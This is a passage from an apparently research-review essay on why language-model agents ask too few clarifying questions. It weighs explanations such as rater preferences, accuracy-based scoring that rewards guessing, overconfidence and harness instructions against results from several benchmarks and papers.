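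The preference for direct advice is mild, and preferences often differed between datasets. The findings are correlations, so the raters may have disliked something else about the replies that asked questions. The analysis left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, which make up much of language agents' work.

Shaikh and colleagues (2023) tested how training affects the questions a model asks. In UltraFeedback, a synthetic preference dataset, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. They trained Mistral 7B (2023) first on example conversations and then on UltraFeedback, saving ten versions of the model during each stage. The example conversations had no clear effect on how closely the timing of the model's questions matched that of human supporters. Training on UltraFeedback made the match steadily worse,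 and follow-up questions fell from 20% of the model's messages to 16%. Clarifying questions made up less than 1% of messages before and after, so we can learn little about them from this experiment.

People don't seem to dislike questions when they see what the questions lead to. In *Is That Clear?*, people who answered two questions before getting a recommendation were more satisfied and accepted 60% of the recommendations unchanged, compared with 46% for people who got theirs straight away. Their recommendations reflected their answers, so we can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of a better fit. A rater who compares single replies sees neither effect. The result is consistent with the gains Zhang and colleagues got by rating questions according to the answers that followed.

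Rewarding agents for questions that a judge model rates highly can also fail. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, agents rewarded this way did slightly worse on average than agents that asked nothing, while agents rewarded for information gain did better. The differences are small, but they suggest that a judge model can rate a question highly even when it doesn't help the agent.

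All this evidence comes from old or small models. It supports the view that preference ratings are one reason models ask less than they could, but it doesn't show how much the ratings affect the strongest 2026 models.

### Guesses can score and questions can't

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models learn to guess because of how they are tested. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know" and a request for clarification. An agent that is 70% sure the analyst means fiscal quarters can expect 0.7 points from guessing and 0 from asking, and guessing would still score higher on average if it were only 5% sure.

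In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that next-word prediction and accuracy-based tests both reward unwarranted guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used accuracy-based scoring, including SWE-bench, in which a change to a program either passes its tests or fails them. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but may still rank an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up information.

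"Why Language Models Hallucinate" is about false statements of fact, and its definition of an error doesn't cover cases where the user meant something the request doesn't state. In its example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about mobile phones. Nothing in the request shows that the answer is wrong. The paper's argument that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing still applies, because it assumes only that the model is unsure which answers the grader will accept, and that may depend on what the user meant.

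The argument also depends on a question ending the attempt. If a user replies, the same all-or-nothing scoring can favour asking. Suppose a clear reply would raise the agent's chance of choosing the right quarters from 70% to 95%. Asking would then score 0.95 points on average, and guessing 0.7. On this reasoning, tests and training tasks discourage asking when nobody can reply.

Giving a model a user who replies may not be enough to make it ask. In the CIGAsk experiments, a model rewarded only for its final answers seldom asked, even though a simulated user could reply. A model that seldom asks has few chances to learn that asking increases its reward, which may be why a separate bonus for asking made such a difference.

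Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" scores 0. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a guess with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2 on average, and the model should say "I don't know". At t = 0.5 a wrong answer loses 1 point, the same guess scores 0.4 on average, and the model should answer. This would discourage reckless guesses, but it wouldn't teach a model to ask, because saying "I don't know" scores as well as asking a good question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories (correct, incorrect and "I don't know") leave out several other ways to signal uncertainty, including asking.

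No one has measured how much these incentives reduce asking in practice. Tests can influence a model only through what developers choose to train for, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The explanation also predicts that models will ask too few questions everywhere, but on the puzzles about flats and meetings, GPT-6 Astra (2026) more often made the opposite mistake of not acting when it had enough information.

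### Models don't notice the gap

A model can't ask about a gap in its knowledge that it hasn't noticed. If this is the main reason models ask too little, we would expect them to be confident when they are wrong and to ask more when the gap is obvious.

In Matsnev's tests, GPT-5.1 (2025) was far more confident than its success rate justified. The GPT models in HiL-Bench mostly failed by acting on a wrong belief without noticing that anything was missing. In AM-Bench, agents asked far more often about missing goals, which soon stop the work, than about missing constraints, which let it continue.

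Overconfidence may itself come from training that favours direct answers and guesses. Kalai and colleagues argue that, by one measure, a model's confidence roughly matches its accuracy after it learns to predict text and before developers train it further. Movva and colleagues cite earlier findings that training on HH-RLHF increases overconfidence. If later training teaches a model to sound sure, and the model comes to treat its first reading of a request as settled, then later removing the incentive for direct answers and guesses wouldn't make it uncertain again. The developer would have to train it to look for gaps in the request.

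Some models notice that information is missing and still don't ask. On Song and colleagues' everyday tasks, most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions, so they almost certainly noticed that something was unspecified. Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a HiL-Bench task was impossible and then handed in an empty result, so better detection wouldn't have helped there.

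### Models can't plan an inquiry, or lack a causal model of other minds

Moore and colleagues predicted that a persuader with planning theory of mind would do well when the target's mental states were hidden, and would gain little from having them revealed. People fitted this pattern, but OpenAI's o3 (2025) did well only when the mental states were revealed.

This is good evidence that o3 had trouble with the inquiry as a whole, but o3 did ask questions. The answers had little influence on what it then told the target. Poor planning or the lack of a model of other minds therefore better explains why a model makes little use of the answers than why it doesn't ask. Either problem could still lead to less asking indirectly, because a model that can't use the answers gets no reward in training for asking and may stop.

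Models evidently don't have this difficulty in every setting. o1-preview (2024) won most of its hidden games once it had a form to fill in. The best models on HiL-Bench's leaderboard now pass most of its tasks, so they can ask a series of questions. But the missing pieces of information in its tasks are independent of one another, and the answers are facts about the task. A persuader in MindGames has to combine what the target knows with what the target values before deciding what to disclose, and success on HiL-Bench doesn't show that a model can do this.

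It is still unclear whether models ask less than they could because they struggle to plan or because they struggle to model other people's minds. The rare-metals version of MindGames suggests that planning is the problem, but its result comes from only 20 games per model.

### Software and instructions discourage questions

A model may be willing to ask but work in a harness that makes asking difficult, or under instructions to get on with the task. If so, the same model should ask much more in one setting than in another, as DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) did in AM-Bench.

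Instructions can also change how often a model asks without much improving its judgement of when to ask. Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 (2022) to ask clarifying questions when necessary and to use follow-up questions to continue the conversation. Follow-ups rose from 11% to 42% of its messages, compared with 28% for human supporters. Agreement with the supporters about when to ask rose only from 0.12 to 0.26, where 1 is perfect, and for clarifying questions it was slightly worse than chance.

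Much of the variation in how often models ask remains when the software is the same. The nine 2026 models in *PersonaCUABench* used the same harness and tools, but on action tasks Grok 4.6 almost never asked and GPT-6 Astra asked in more than half of its runs. The models in *InteractComp* rarely asked even though they were instructed to identify all missing information first. When Liu told two small models not to bother the user, their success rate fell only slightly.

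Not all developers discourage questions. *Is That Clear?* cites OpenAI's documentation for its deep research tool and Anthropic's for its agent-building kit as evidence that assistants are beginning to ask before they answer. But a feature's documentation doesn't establish how an agent behaves in a given product. A developer may want its model to ask questions, while a business using the model instructs it to keep conversations short or runs it overnight, when nobody is there to reply. The AM-Bench researchers ran Codex with nobody there to reply.

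To measure the effect of instructions, researchers could run the same underspecified requests with a product's full system prompt and with a copy that omits only the sentences related to asking questions. They would need to count useful questions separately, because Shaikh and colleagues' result suggests that the total number of questions could rise without much benefit.

### Not asking is often the right choice

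Questions take up people's time, and an agent's best guess is often good enough. If models ask little for this reason, they should stay silent mainly when a guess is likely to be right or a mistake is easy to undo, and forcing them to ask should bring no benefit.

Some results suggest that asking is not always useful. Without asking any questions, Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) completed most of the LHAW tasks that had benign gaps. Requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question hurt its performance on *PersonaCUABench*'s action tasks when it already had the complete instruction.

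The value of asking also depends on who made the request. Among the runs that lost points in *PersonaCUABench*, unstated requirements were the main cause in 22.9% of those with older personas and 6.2% of those with experts. An agent therefore has less to gain from asking an expert what was left out. If it asks everyone equally often, it will either bother experts or miss requirements that older users forgot to mention.

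*Is That Clear?* reports a drawback of asking besides interruption, which is that people may check recommendations less carefully after answering questions. Each participant saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the brief. For instance, one recommended a smart lock with a two-week installation time when the brief required installation within a week. People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading a recommendation before evaluating it, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. Acceptance was 60% when a question had touched on the part of the decision that contained the mistake, and 43% when it hadn't.

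A question can therefore make a later mistake more harmful, since the user is less likely to catch it. This matters most for agents that are poor at acting on answers. An agent that asks about installation and then ignores the deadline may leave the user worse off than one that never asked, because the user now believes the agent has dealt with the subject. The participants' choices were hypothetical, so they may have checked less carefully than they would with their own money, but this applied equally to both groups.

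Still, this explanation doesn't justify most of the failures in benchmarks. HiL-Bench includes only tasks that models almost always fail without asking. Agents also don't seem to save their questions for important moments, since more than half of the questions in *PersonaCUABench* were about requirements the user had already stated.

A weaker version of the explanation is more plausible. Most requests may be clear enough that a model does well on average by going ahead without asking. A model that has learned to do this would also go ahead on the few requests where doing so is a mistake, and those are the requests that researchers collect.

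### Which explanations the experiments can separate

Researchers have changed three things to find out why agents don't ask. They have supplied the missing information, made the agent ask, and rewarded it for useful questions. The explanations predict different results:

| Why the model doesn't ask | Information supplied | Made to ask | Rewarded for useful questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters prefer answers | Better | Better | Better |
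| Guesses can score, questions can't | Better | Better | Better |
| It doesn't notice the gap | Better | Better only if it then looks for the gap | Better if it learns to spot gaps |
| It can't plan an inquiry | Better | Little change | Better only if it learns to plan |
| Software or instructions discourage it | Better | Better | Better, but new instructions might do as well |
| Not asking is right | Little change | No gain, or worse | Little change |

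Supplying the information separates only the last explanation from the rest, and only imperfectly. In the revealed condition, the agent gets the fact without asking, so that condition measures the benefit of knowing the fact but not the burden of finding it out. An agent may do better with a fact that still isn't worth interrupting someone for.

Models ask more informative questions when forced to ask, but three of the explanations predict this improvement, because raters, scoring and instructions would each produce a model that can ask well but usually doesn't. Researchers can identify the effect of instructions by changing the harness or the prompt. To separate the effects of raters and scoring, they would need to compare saved versions of one model from before and after each kind of training. Shaikh and colleagues did this for preference ratings, and others could do it for training on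 test scores with any model whose developer releases the intermediate versions.

Improvement after training is the weakest evidence about why a model originally asked too little, because training may supply a skill the model lacked. Qwen3 32B (2025) pointed out more gaps after Elfeki and colleagues rewarded it for doing so. It may have learned to notice gaps, or it may already have noticed them and learned that mentioning them was rewarded. Either change would raise the pass rate.

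Even a well-run forced-question test can mislead if the question comes at the wrong time. *PersonaCUABench* required GPT-6 Astra to ask before it took any action, including opening a web page. An agent can find some gaps only by looking through the material, as in HiL-Bench's database tasks, so one that asks poor questions at the start might have asked good ones later in the task.

### Why one explanation won't fit every model

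Reluctance to ask explains only part of the problem, even in the best case for the view that models know how to ask and only need encouragement. That case is GPT-5 (2025) in *InteractComp*. Its accuracy doubled when it had to ask, but that closed less than half of the gap to its score with the full description. The rest of the gap must come from its choice of questions or its use of the replies.

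This view fits other models less well. GPT-4o-mini (2024) did no better on the same benchmark when it was required to ask questions, so encouraging it to ask more would have wasted the user's time. When Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) failed, it had usually already searched and asked questions. The model families in HiL-Bench also failed in different ways, so one remedy wouldn't suit all of them.

The cause can also change with the task. GPT-5 asked too few questions when identifying an obscure sport, and forcing it to ask more helped. But forcing it to ask made it much worse at ambiguous questions about company accounts. Its general willingness to ask can't explain both results.

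When GPT-6 Astra was required to ask in *PersonaCUABench*, its average score with the personas didn't improve, so reluctance to ask can't have been what limited its score there. The researchers conclude that the main difficulty was applying what the user said throughout a long series of actions.

A developer whose agent seldom asks could therefore start by making it ask questions on a sample of real requests and reading the exchanges. If the results improve, it would be sensible to change the instructions or the reward next. If they don't, the exchanges should show whether the agent asked about the wrong thing, got an unhelpful reply or ignored a good one. Encouraging questions before knowing this could lead the agent to ask more about things the user has already said.
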